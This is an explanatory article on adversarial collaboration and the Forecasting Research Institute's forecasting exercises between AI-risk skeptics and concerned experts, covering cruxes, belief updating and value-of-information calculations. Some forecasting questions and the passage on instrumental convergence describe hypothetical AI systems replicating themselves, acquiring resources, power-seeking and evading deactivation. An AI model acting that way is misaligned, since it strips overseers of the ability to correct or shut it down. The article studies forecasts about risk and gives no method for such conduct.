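# Adversarial collaborations on AI risk: agreeing in advance what would change skeptics' and concerned experts' minds

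## What an adversarial collaboration is and why AI risk became the subject of one

An adversarial collaboration is a research project run jointly by people on opposite sides of a dispute. They agree beforehand on what evidence would count for or against each side, gather that evidence, and publish the results regardless of which side they support. Psychologists developed the practice for disputes about experiments. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make forecasts and how to judge them, applied it to the question of whether artificial intelligence could destroy humanity.

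Informed people's views on that question are very hard to reconcile. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in March 2024, describes 22 people, half worried about AI and half skeptical, who spent eight weeks on the question in spring 2023. At the outset, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median skeptic gave 0.10%, which is 250 times lower. After eight weeks the medians were 20% and 0.12%, still more than 160 times apart. All eleven skeptics had already taken part in a 2022 tournament whose participants debated this risk, among others, for four months.

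It is surprising that people who traded evidence and reasons for that long did not end up closer together. Either they had failed to understand one another, or their disagreement rests on something this kind of argument does not address. FRI's researchers wanted to find out which, using a method borrowed from psychology.

### Kahneman's way of disagreeing

The name and most of the rules come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he traced the idea to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, over the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result would come in as he had predicted, and within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it fit her theory after all. He did the same when she tested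 his theory.

Kahneman named this the "15 IQ point benefit". He explained that before a result is known, people reason forward from their theory. To reach an outcome the theory does not predict, they would have to add a complication, which is hard to think of in advance, so they concede that the test is fair. Once they know the result, they can reason backward from it, and the complication comes easily. Even a sincere statement of "this would change my mind" is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds about what the speaker will do after seeing the result.

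Kahneman favored adversarial collaboration even though minds rarely change, partly because he thought the usual alternative was worse. He had spent years as a target of what he called "angry science", the cycle of critique, reply and rejoinder in which each side attacks the weakest argument in a caricature of the other and nobody concedes anything. He also thought that researchers tend, without noticing, to choose experiments likely to favor their own theory. An adversary pushes for the experiments most likely to count against that theory.

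Kahneman's hardest collaboration was with Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They disagreed about a puzzle in which a fictional woman, Linda, is outspoken, bright and a veteran of anti-nuclear protests. Most people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig believed that this error, the conjunction effect, would vanish if people estimated frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, and if the wording made clear that "and" meant both things at once. Hertwig had two rewordings, and Kahneman expected the error to persist with "and are" but accepted that "who are" would remove it.

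Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, reported three jointly designed experiments, in which separate groups of students made each estimate:

- In the first, students put the number of bank tellers at 24.6 per 100 on average and the number of feminist bank tellers, under the "and are" wording, at 40.2. Kahneman was right about that. The error also survived "who are", which neither man had predicted.
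- Hertwig then asked for a version without the unrelated filler item on the questionnaire. The averages came out at 21.4 and 21.8, and the error was gone.
- Kahneman asked for a version with several filler items and a ranking task, and the error came back (14.3 against 22.8).

Each man then interpreted the pattern in his own way, and the authors admit at the start of the paper that they still disagree. They propose judging such projects by whether the projects produce surprising results and new testable hypotheses, a lower bar than agreement and probably a more realistic one.

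Mellers and colleagues drew an eight-point protocol from the experience, and several of the points are meant to keep participants from explaining away unwelcome results. The participants look for results that would change their minds "at least to some extent". They state in advance how they would interpret results that go against them, and the arbiter writes this down so that nobody can misremember it later. Everyone accepts beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one of the parties if the other refuses to cooperate.

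The authors believed they had invented the method, but Edwin Locke, another psychologist, told them otherwise. An *Erratum* (2001) to the paper acknowledges that Locke had done something similar with two "antagonists", Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. The three published their paper in 1988.

Two psychologists, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, have since tried to make the practice routine through the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania. They ask each side to state the other's position in a way that the other accepts as fair. Together, the two sides design a test that both consider fair and that both agree, before seeing any data, could change their minds. They then publish jointly, whatever the result. Tetlock, who is also known for his research on forecasting, is the link to AI because he co-wrote *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

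For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 collaborations whether beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported that they had, 24% reported that they had not, and about 41% gave answers that the researchers could only code as "complicated". None said that the results favored their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their adversary had not moved enough. Still, 27 of the 29 would do it again, some only under particular conditions. Everyone who answered came from a project that had been published or was close to publication, so these figures may well overstate how well the method works. They are still a useful baseline for the AI exercise, because they show that it is close to normal for two groups to finish roughly where they started, even in fields where the adversaries can run an experiment.

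### From experiments to cruxes

No such experiment can test whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and if AI does cause extinction, the outcome will come too late to resolve the disagreement. The adversaries therefore need something they can observe much sooner and on which their long-run forecasts depend, usually called a "crux".

The word "crux" owes much of its popularity in debates about AI to "double crux", a conversation method that the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning, began teaching in the 2010s. A belief is a crux for you if giving it up would change your mind about the matter in dispute. In a double crux conversation, two people look for a belief that is a crux for both of them and about which they disagree. Suppose Ana fears that AI will end humanity and Ben does not. Ana would stop worrying if she learned that advanced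 AI systems will always let their operators switch them off, and Ben would start worrying if he learned that they won't. They can now discuss off switches instead of extinction, a narrower topic on which they might find evidence that would change one of their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues use "crux" more loosely and quantify it. Their cruxes are questions about the future, most of which will be answered by 2030, and the answer need only shift a person's forecast for 2100 by some amount. Such a crux may matter a great deal to one side and hardly at all to the other. They also take into account how likely each answer is. A skeptic might say that some alarming event would change her mind completely, but if she gives it a one in ten thousand chance of happening, she does not expect to learn much by waiting for it. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a "red flag" rather than a crux,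 though they note that people elsewhere often use "crux" for both.

### The 2022 tournament

FRI first tried to address the disagreement with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June through October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions about world events. The others were experts on AI or on dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The participants worked through four stages of deliberation. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers designed the incentives to reward both accurate forecasts and written rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave participants a reason to persuade one another with good arguments.

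The two groups did not reach agreement. The median AI expert ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%, about an eighth as much. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The experts also gave higher figures than the superforecasters for the other extinction risks, but the gap was largest for AI.

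The disagreement over extinction is odd because the two groups often agreed about the near future of AI. The experts forecast that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters forecast 2035, a small gap compared with the one over extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the groups about equally accurate overall on short-term questions, so their track record doesn't show which group to believe.

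Nobody changed their mind, and the organizers discuss why in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). They argue that this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners who adjust their probabilities to each new piece of evidence. It is less puzzling if they were ordinary people who look for confirmation of what they already think, especially when no one can embarrass them by checking the answer. In support, the organizers point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. The overestimates do suggest that these believers misjudged what the others thought. The difference between their near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence, because anyone who sincerely expects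 the danger to come from much more capable systems, some decades off, would produce the same pattern.

Outside readers blamed the tournament. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments for AI extinction before. He thought this might be true even of the "AI experts", if they were "people who make robot arms or something". He doubted that even a smart person could absorb the case in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, described the opposite problem. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where worry about AI is common, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people might think recent AI progress was hype, so he arrived unprepared to argue with them.

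If the two sides disagreed because of thin engagement, weak experts or arguments that weren't understood, as these complaints suggest, then a small group of well-chosen people who discuss only AI, with moderators to help them, should converge. FRI tried to set up those conditions in its 2023 exercise. The researchers also considered some less comfortable explanations. The two sides might expect different things to happen by 2030, in which case they should agree once they suppose that a particular development has occurred. They might disagree only about the longer run, which no early observation can settle. Or the dispute might come from deeper differences that aren't really about AI, such as how far to trust a long chain of theoretical reasoning or how resilient human societies are.

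### The two groups and their question

FRI recruited eleven people for each side. The **skeptics** were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and whose reasoning had impressed the researchers or other participants. The **concerned participants** were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, all of whom FRI expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, suggested people for this group, as did others in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is widespread.

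FRI chose these people because their views were far apart and they could explain them, so neither group is a representative sample and the medians describe only the participants. Views also varied widely within each group. Initial forecasts ranged from 0.0000001% to 3% among the skeptics and from 4% to 65% among the concerned, so the most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant were only one percentage point apart.

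"Skeptic" is also a slightly unfair label, because several members of that group called themselves concerned about AI. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The dispute was over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which Rosenberg and colleagues call the **ultimate question**. They defined an **existential catastrophe** as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100. In such a collapse, for at least a million years, either world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population stays below one million. World output today is around a hundred times the $1 trillion threshold.

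This definition is strict enough to exclude a disaster that kills nine people in ten if the survivors eventually rebuild, as well as a future in which people live on in a world run by AI systems. The skeptics' forecasts are tiny partly because killing everyone, including people in the remotest places, would be difficult. When FRI asked instead about AI causing the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median skeptic's forecast rose to 1%. The median concerned participant gave 32%.

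## How the 2023 exercise was run and how its indicators were chosen

FRI wanted people who could disagree without falling out, and it chose the skeptics partly because they had been collaborative in the 2022 tournament. For the concerned group, it started with names Open Philanthropy's staff had suggested, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and among generalists at places such as Rethink Priorities, a think tank, and Epoch, which studies trends in AI. Several concerned participants had strong public track records on short-term forecasts, so the groups did not divide neatly into good forecasters and AI experts.

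Rosenberg and colleagues use aliases to keep participants anonymous. Skeptics have aliases beginning with A to K (Blake, Gus, Flint), and concerned participants have aliases beginning with P to Z (Teshi, Wesley, Yael).

### Eight weeks of argument

The exercise ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. To prepare, the skeptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, along with other material on AI risk that the foundation's staff recommended. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from the AI company DeepMind, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Open Philanthropy. The concerned participants did not get this extra preparation.

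Participants first forecast the ultimate question and wrote down their reasons. Most of the discussion then took place on a private online forum, where moderators started threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with one member of the other group, in which they had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long, and left a few pairs to talk on their own.

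FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks and paid them by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for. The median concerned participant worked 31, not far above the minimum of 24.

### From 250 ideas to four questions

The participants and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks FRI picked roughly 11 of the most promising, quickly turned them into forecasting questions, and asked everyone for a "flash" forecast, which meant spending about ten minutes on each. Three rounds of this produced 33 questions. FRI then rewrote the best ones with stricter definitions and asked for about an hour's work on each. Only four questions got that far:

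- whether ARC Evals, an organization now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation (the **autonomous replication question**)
- whether, by 2030, AIs will kill large numbers of people in two separate events, the second deadlier than the first ("escalating warning shots")
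- a question about AI regulation
- whether economic growth will exceed 15% in some year before 2070, the only one of the four with a date later than 2030.

For each question, participants gave the chance that the crux would happen and the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. FRI used these answers and each participant's overall forecast to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the crux did not happen. Suppose someone's overall forecast is 20%, she gives the crux a 50% chance, and she would raise her forecast to 30% if it happened. Her forecast if it doesn't happen must then be 10%, because the two cases have to average 20%. Someone with an overall forecast of 10% couldn't consistently give the same two answers, because half of 30% is already 15%. FRI dropped 13 observations, about 2% of the total, for being incoherent.

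Participants could interpret the "if" as asking how much the event itself would change the risk, or they could treat the event as a clue to what the world was like in 2030. For example, US AI regulations might reduce the risk, but their passage might also mean that AI systems had become alarming enough to force the government to act. Based on the written rationales, Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants treated the events as clues. A participant who forecast a higher risk if regulations passed therefore did not necessarily think the regulations would be harmful.

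The flash version gave participants ten minutes, which is very little time for questions like these. FRI asked about escalating warning shots in both the flash version and an hour-long version, and the answers were very different. In the flash version, the median concerned participant's forecast would have risen to 37% if the events happened. In the hour-long version, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting point. Individual answers to the longer version also varied widely, with one concerned participant at 90% and another at 6%.

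The autonomous replication question was a little more stable. The concerned group's median chance of a "yes" was 40% in the flash version and 25% in the longer one, though FRI had also changed the wording slightly. The median skeptic gave 1% both times. Small differences between questions that forecasters never spent more than ten minutes on are probably noise.

The wording of the indicators also caused trouble. Both groups thought a lot depended on **instrumental convergence**, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Yet the median participant on each side said four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it would not change their forecast. Ume, a concerned participant, thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. Wesley complained that everything depended on who judged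 what counted, which made the forecast "essentially meaningless". Several definitions also confused a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the forum LessWrong. The reader thought one criterion was much harder to meet than those listed beside it, because meeting it would take a team of human engineers if the model was built for specialized hardware.

FRI also asked about each crux separately, so nobody knows how participants would react if several surprising events happened together. That matters because the events are probably linked. For example, if evaluators find that AI models seek power, it is also more likely that AI can write and deploy other AI systems.

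The LessWrong essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises the more basic worry that giving everyone the same conditional questions may miss the concepts they would have used in their own models. People often disagree because they divide up the world differently. Shared questions can still show which events matter most to whom.

### Indicators from expert interviews

FRI had another source of candidate cruxes, a project in which experts built their own models one at a time, with no opponent present. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters.

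A conditional tree is a diagram of events that make some outcome more or less likely, with a number for how much each event changes the odds. In the authors' made-up example, the outcome is catching an infection. Learning that someone is vaccinated halves the probability, and learning that the person has also been exposed multiplies it by 3.5. Interviewees picked up the idea in about ten minutes. The rest of the hour usually went as follows:

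1. The interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000.
2. The interviewee brainstormed events that might happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would be a sign of danger, then chose one and described it in more detail. The event had to be at least 10% likely, which ruled out dramatic but far-fetched ones.
3. The interviewee gave a new probability of extinction, supposing that the event had happened.
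4. The two repeated the process for later dates, originally 2050 and 2070, so that the tree followed one path of increasingly strong warning signs.

People who expected fast AI progress found those dates unsuitable, so FRI began letting interviewees choose their own. It also offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

Few of the experts interviewed suggested anything precise enough to settle as a yes-or-no question, and FRI didn't want to spend the experts' time on definitions, so its own writers drafted several versions of each idea. They looked for ways a question might resolve "yes" on a technicality, or "no" when the thing the expert feared had happened. They also adjusted thresholds so that the answer wouldn't be obvious in advance. They ended up with 75 questions, including whether, by 2030, AI systems will have restricted people's lives on a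 large scale in some country, for instance by preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

To test whether the interviews had produced more informative questions, McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. They used forecasts from eight superforecasters to measure each question's value of information (VOI), which is roughly how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast of the ultimate question. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later dates, the average ratio was eleven, but that difference was not statistically significant.

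The comparison somewhat favors FRI's method. FRI's writers were trying to find questions that bear on extinction. Forecasting platforms do not try to do this, and the authors acknowledge that people there often choose questions that interest them for their own sake. The result supports the modest claim that looking for informative questions works better than borrowing popular ones. Eight forecasters, all fairly skeptical about AI risk, are too few to support much more.

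About 20% of the interview questions concerned harms caused by AI, compared with 7% of a larger set of platform questions. For alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, the figures were 20% and 12%. These differences partly reflect who FRI interviewed, since 13 of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%.

One of the 33 flash questions in the 2023 exercise is whether developers will try, by 2030, to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it displays "power-seeking behavior". The interview project has a similar question with a date of 2050 and a threshold of $5 million.

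The main drawback of the interviews is the labor they require. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and perhaps using language models or crowdsourcing for part of the work. The public can now forecast four of the most informative questions, along with the ultimate question, in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on Metaculus, a large forecasting platform.

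### How far the forecasts moved

The skeptics' median forecast rose slightly, from 0.10% to 0.12%, but individual skeptics moved in both directions. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more raised a forecast only to correct a typo. The group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. That group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and its mean fell from 28.4% to 23.8%.

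Three of the six participants who lowered their estimates cited policy responses to AI, so the drops do not necessarily mean that the skeptics' arguments persuaded them. GPT-4 had come out just before the exercise began, and governments and the public were starting to react. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because the public conversation had shifted so far that a slowdown in AI research seemed more feasible. Another went from 25% to 20% because relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected.

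In the third case, which is less clear-cut, the participant went from 21% to 18% after "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation", which had not really been part of the original forecast. The exercise may well have prompted that thinking, even if no skeptic's argument did.

Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans arose, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that falls short of it, and one gave no reason. So at most a few people changed their estimates because of something they learned in the exercise. The exercise had no comparison group of similar people who only followed the news that spring, so we can separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of events only by relying on the participants' own explanations.

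Those explanations fit poorly with what the concerned group said about cruxes. Its members often did not expect particular policies to change their forecasts much. The median concerned participant gave 21% whether or not the US government required testing of AI systems before deployment. Yet several people substantially changed their forecasts after policy attention increased. This is the reverse of Kahneman's worry, because some people changed their minds over the kind of thing they had expected to matter little. A general shift in political attention is a bigger event than one testing rule, so this isn't a flat contradiction, but Rosenberg and colleagues count the mismatch as a reason to doubt that people can predict their own updates.

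Such limited movement is in line with what Isch and colleagues found in other adversarial collaborations, but the journal version made it the main point. That version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), takes up 17 pages of the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*, a peer-reviewed journal. Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, where the 2024 subtitle referred to its "potential and pitfalls". Harrison Durland, who had helped edit the 2024 report, and Otto Kuusela, a co-author of *Conditional Trees*, joined the author list, and Rose Hadshar is no longer on it.

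### Could each side state the other's case?

One explanation for the stalemate is that the two sides still didn't understand each other. FRI tested this in a survey after the exercise, which asked everyone for the best three arguments put forward by each side. The researchers grouped the answers into themes and compared what each side said for itself with what its opponents said on its behalf. The themes match up roughly like this:

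| Argument, as its own side put it | Did the other side list it? |
|---|---|
| **Skeptics, for lower risk** | |
| Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples | Yes |
| Humans will probably solve alignment and control | Roughly: humans have controlled other dangerous technologies |
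| There is little evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people | Not as a separate theme |
| 2100 is too soon | Not as a separate theme |
| **Concerned participants, for higher risk** | |
| Many things would have to go *right* for humanity to survive | No |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to unprecedented technology | Yes |
| AI progress is very fast | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Yes, as something that "may be" likely |
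| Alignment is a hard, unsolved problem | Yes |
| Short-term incentives make developers incautious | Yes |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that each side understood the other's views well, and most of the table supports that conclusion. Blake, a skeptic, wrote one summary as an exasperated member of the concerned group, accusing the skeptics of "smug dismissiveness".

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement at the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned side's list, which reverses the skeptics' own main argument. Teshi had explained the difference during the exercise. Skeptics tend to assume that humanity survives unless events A, B, C and D all happen, and multiplying the probabilities of those events gives a tiny number. Many concerned participants instead assume that humanity survives only if X, Y and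 Z all happen, which makes survival unlikely by the same calculation. Someone who doesn't see that the other side starts from the opposite assumption can know all its other arguments and still not understand its forecast.

This omission may be less serious than it looks. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant, Yael, as giving the argument in the survey, so it may not have been in most people's top three. Wesley also made the argument to Blake in a call, so at least one skeptic had heard it.

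Similarly, none of the concerned side's themes was that 2100 is too soon, although a few individual answers came close. Timing was one of the largest differences between the groups. The median answer for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics.

The test was also fairly lenient, because the researchers judged the match themselves and did not directly ask participants whether the other group had understood their arguments. The Adversarial Collaboration Project's standard is stricter because it requires the opponent to accept the summary as fair. FRI did ask participants what they thought of the other group in general. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied or worse. Some added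 that the other group had misunderstood them or got its facts wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues accept that people who can summarize an argument may still lack a deeper understanding of it, which may take longer to reach. They claim only that misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main source of the disagreement. That seems right, because a skeptic who fully understood the missing argument would still have to be persuaded that disaster is the right default assumption, and the groups openly disagreed about that.

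### Objections to the sample

FRI deliberately limited the group to twenty-two people so that each could engage deeply. With so few participants, the ranking of many cruxes could easily have differed by chance. Rosenberg and colleagues found that only a few questions kept a high rank once they allowed for this uncertainty.

Open Philanthropy's role is a more obvious target for criticism. The foundation paid for the exercise and was involved in the concerned group's recruitment, the skeptics' reading and the expert sessions. FRI involved the foundation because critics had said the 2022 tournament lacked experts who could make a compelling case for AI risk, and Open Philanthropy was well placed to find some. If its involvement biased the exercise, it presumably did so toward persuading the skeptics, which makes their lack of movement more striking. The involvement is a bigger problem for treating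 the concerned group's 20% as an expert consensus, because those 11 people came largely through one network and their opinions are unlikely to be independent.

The skeptics' 80 hours are a good answer to Scott Alexander's suspicion that they had never properly absorbed the arguments. The opposite complaint is that worried experts spend too little time with thoughtful skeptics, and the concerned group's 31 hours do less to answer it. FRI notes that the skeptics had extra reading and sessions, but also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. They were more likely to meet deadlines too, and the researchers wonder whether the skeptics were more conscientious.

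A subtler difficulty is that the selection of both groups favored people with settled views. Anyone whose risk estimate had risen above 1% during the months of argument in the 2022 tournament was ineligible to take part as a skeptic, and the concerned participants were people known for presenting the worried view well.

The way FRI selected the superforecasters limits what one can infer from the stalemate. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that if a long, complicated argument fails to move smart people with good forecasting records, that is an "extremely strong signal" that the argument isn't good enough. The commenter would have seen things differently if the superforecasters had all gone up to 1% or 2%. The signal would be strong if FRI had picked superforecasters at random, but FRI had filtered this group for low forecasts after an earlier round of the same debate,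 and people who had not yet made up their minds might have moved further.

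## How the value of a crux is calculated

FRI's measures all start from the rule it used to fill in the missing "no" forecasts: a person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts she would hold after each possible answer to a crux, with the likelier answer counting for more. If U is the ultimate question and C is the crux, then:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

The upright bar means "supposing that", so P(U | C) is her forecast of catastrophe supposing that the crux happens.

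Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a crux a 35% chance of happening, and her forecast would rise to 28% if it did. That case contributes 0.35 × 28, or 9.8 points, to her overall 20. The other 10.2 points must come from the 65% chance that the crux doesn't happen, so her forecast in that case must be 10.2 ÷ 0.65, or about 15.7%.

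So someone who expects to become more worried on average should already be more worried. One skeptic realized this during the exercise, after guessing on a call that there was a 50% chance of changing their forecast in the next seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low." The skeptic raised the forecast tenfold, from 0.000001% to 0.00001%, and later moved it to 0.0001% "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

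### Why skeptics can expect only small changes

The rule limits the probability that people with low forecasts can give to events that would sharply raise those forecasts. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% thinks some event would raise her forecast to 1%. If she gave that event a 20% chance, the case where it happens would alone contribute 0.2%, which is twice her overall forecast. She can give it at most 10%, and then only if her forecast would drop to zero without it. In general, nobody can give more than a one in ten chance to a tenfold rise in their forecast, or one in a hundred to a hundredfold rise.

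People with higher forecasts have much more room to expect large updates. A concerned participant at 25% can consistently think it 75% likely that she will be down to 1% by 2030, if she expects to be at 97% otherwise. A skeptic at 0.1% cannot consistently expect to become a worrier. A skeptic's small expected updates therefore do not by themselves show a closed mind. Saying that no event would change her forecast would be better evidence of one.

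The limit only partly explains this, because the skeptics often stayed well below it. Going by the group's medians, a typical skeptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the autonomous replication question resolved "yes". The rule would have allowed that skeptic to give "yes" a probability of up to 10%, but the median probability they gave it was 1%. The skeptics' expected updates on this question were small because they thought the alarming event was improbable, and the concerned group disagreed with them about that.

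The limit probably did cause errors on another question. FRI asked whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk at 5% or more in 2030. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, and would raise that to 5% if the other superforecasters did, can coherently give this at most a 2% chance. Someone answering in ten minutes could easily exceed that limit. Of the 13 sets of answers that FRI discarded as incoherent or implausible, four came from this question, more than from any other.

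### Value of information

FRI used logarithmic scoring, a method of scoring forecasts, to combine the likelihood of each answer and the size of the change it would cause into one number. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. With base-10 logarithms, a forecaster who gave 10% to an event that happened scores −1, one who gave it 1% scores −2, and one who gave it 0.1% scores −3. Scores closer to zero are better.

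Now suppose that she replaces an old forecast with a new one, and that the new one is right. The improvement she should expect in her score is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

The **value of information (VOI)** is the average of this improvement over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

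For Alice, D is about 0.0080 if the crux happens and 0.0027 if it doesn't. Weighting the first by 35% and the second by 65% gives a VOI of 0.0045, the figure Rosenberg and colleagues report for her.

Almost nobody has a feeling for whether 0.0045 is a lot. McCaslin and colleagues found the raw number hard to interpret in their interview project too, and they preferred a measure that FRI had developed only after collecting the forecasts. This is the **percent of maximum**, which compares a question with the best one imaginable, a crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The VOI of the crystal ball depends only on the person's current forecast:

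Maximum VOI = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

At 20%, Alice's maximum is 0.217, so her crux is worth 2.08% of a crystal ball. This is close to what the best questions achieved for the median concerned participant. The maximum is about 0.24 for someone at 25% and 0.0034 for a skeptic at 0.1%, who is already nearly certain and so has about a seventieth as much to learn. Raw VOI is therefore a poor way to compare how open the two groups are to evidence.

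For half of the participants in each group, the most valuable question in the set was worth at least 5% (concerned) or 10% (skeptics) of their maximum, in round figures. Rosenberg and colleagues translate these percentages into examples:

| | Forecast now | Chance of the crux | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concerned participant | 25% | 20% | about 6% | 29.7% | about 5% |
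| A skeptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | about 10% |

A question worth 5% of the maximum can therefore matter a good deal. The concerned participant in the table has a one in five chance of becoming three-quarters less worried.

FRI says it uses logarithms because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than a change from 15% to 18%. The first doubles the risk, while the second raises it by a fifth. In percentage points, the second change is 30 times bigger. The logarithmic measure reduces that ratio only to about nine, so the move from 15% to 18% still has the higher raw VOI. The doubling ranks higher only when each change is measured as a share of that person's maximum, at roughly 5% compared with 0.8%. Anyone who accepts FRI's reason for using logarithms should probably look at percent of maximum before raw VOI.

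For the skeptics, the autonomous replication question ranks eighth by raw VOI but second by percent of maximum.

### Cruxes and red flags

A red flag has little VOI if it almost certainly won't happen. Suppose a skeptic's forecast is 0.1%. One event would raise it tenfold, to 1%, but she gives that event a one in ten thousand chance of happening. Another event would only double her forecast, but she gives it a one in ten chance. The second event has about thirty times the VOI of the first.

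FRI listed red flags separately, along with **green flags**, which are events that would greatly lower someone's forecast. Neither list takes into account how likely the events are. For example, escalating warning shots are a red flag for the skeptics. The median skeptic would raise their forecast to 1.3% if these happened, but gave them only a 0.25% chance of happening.

The high-VOI list is more useful for choosing which questions to research or forecast, because people will probably learn something from the answers. For designing an alarm, the list of red flags is more useful, since an alarm is worth having even if it never goes off.

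A person's VOI also depends on her own estimate of how likely the crux is, which her opponents may think is wrong. FRI calculated a second version that combines one group's updates with the other group's probabilities. Using the skeptics' updates and the concerned participants' probabilities, it shows how much the concerned participants expect the skeptics to learn. On the autonomous replication question, this figure is about 120 times higher than the skeptics' own, and the question moves from eighth place to second. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that such a difference is an opportunity for a bet, in which one side tells the other, "you're going to be more (or less) surprised than you think".

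### Value of discrimination

VOI concerns one person at a time, and a question can teach two people a great deal without bringing them any closer together. The **value of discrimination (VOD)** measures the expected change in their disagreement. To measure how far apart two forecasts are, FRI asks what each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's forecast, if the other is right, and adds the two gains together:

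Disagreement = D(his forecast, her forecast) + D(her forecast, his forecast)

VOD is today's disagreement minus the disagreement the two sides should expect once they know the answer. It is positive for a **convergent crux** and negative for a **divergent crux**. The best possible question would remove all of the disagreement, so a question's VOD as a percent of maximum is the share of today's disagreement it is expected to remove.

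The two people usually disagree about how likely the crux is, and the expected disagreement depends on whose probability is used. FRI combines their probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds. It converts each probability into odds, multiplies the two, takes the square root, and converts the result back into a probability.

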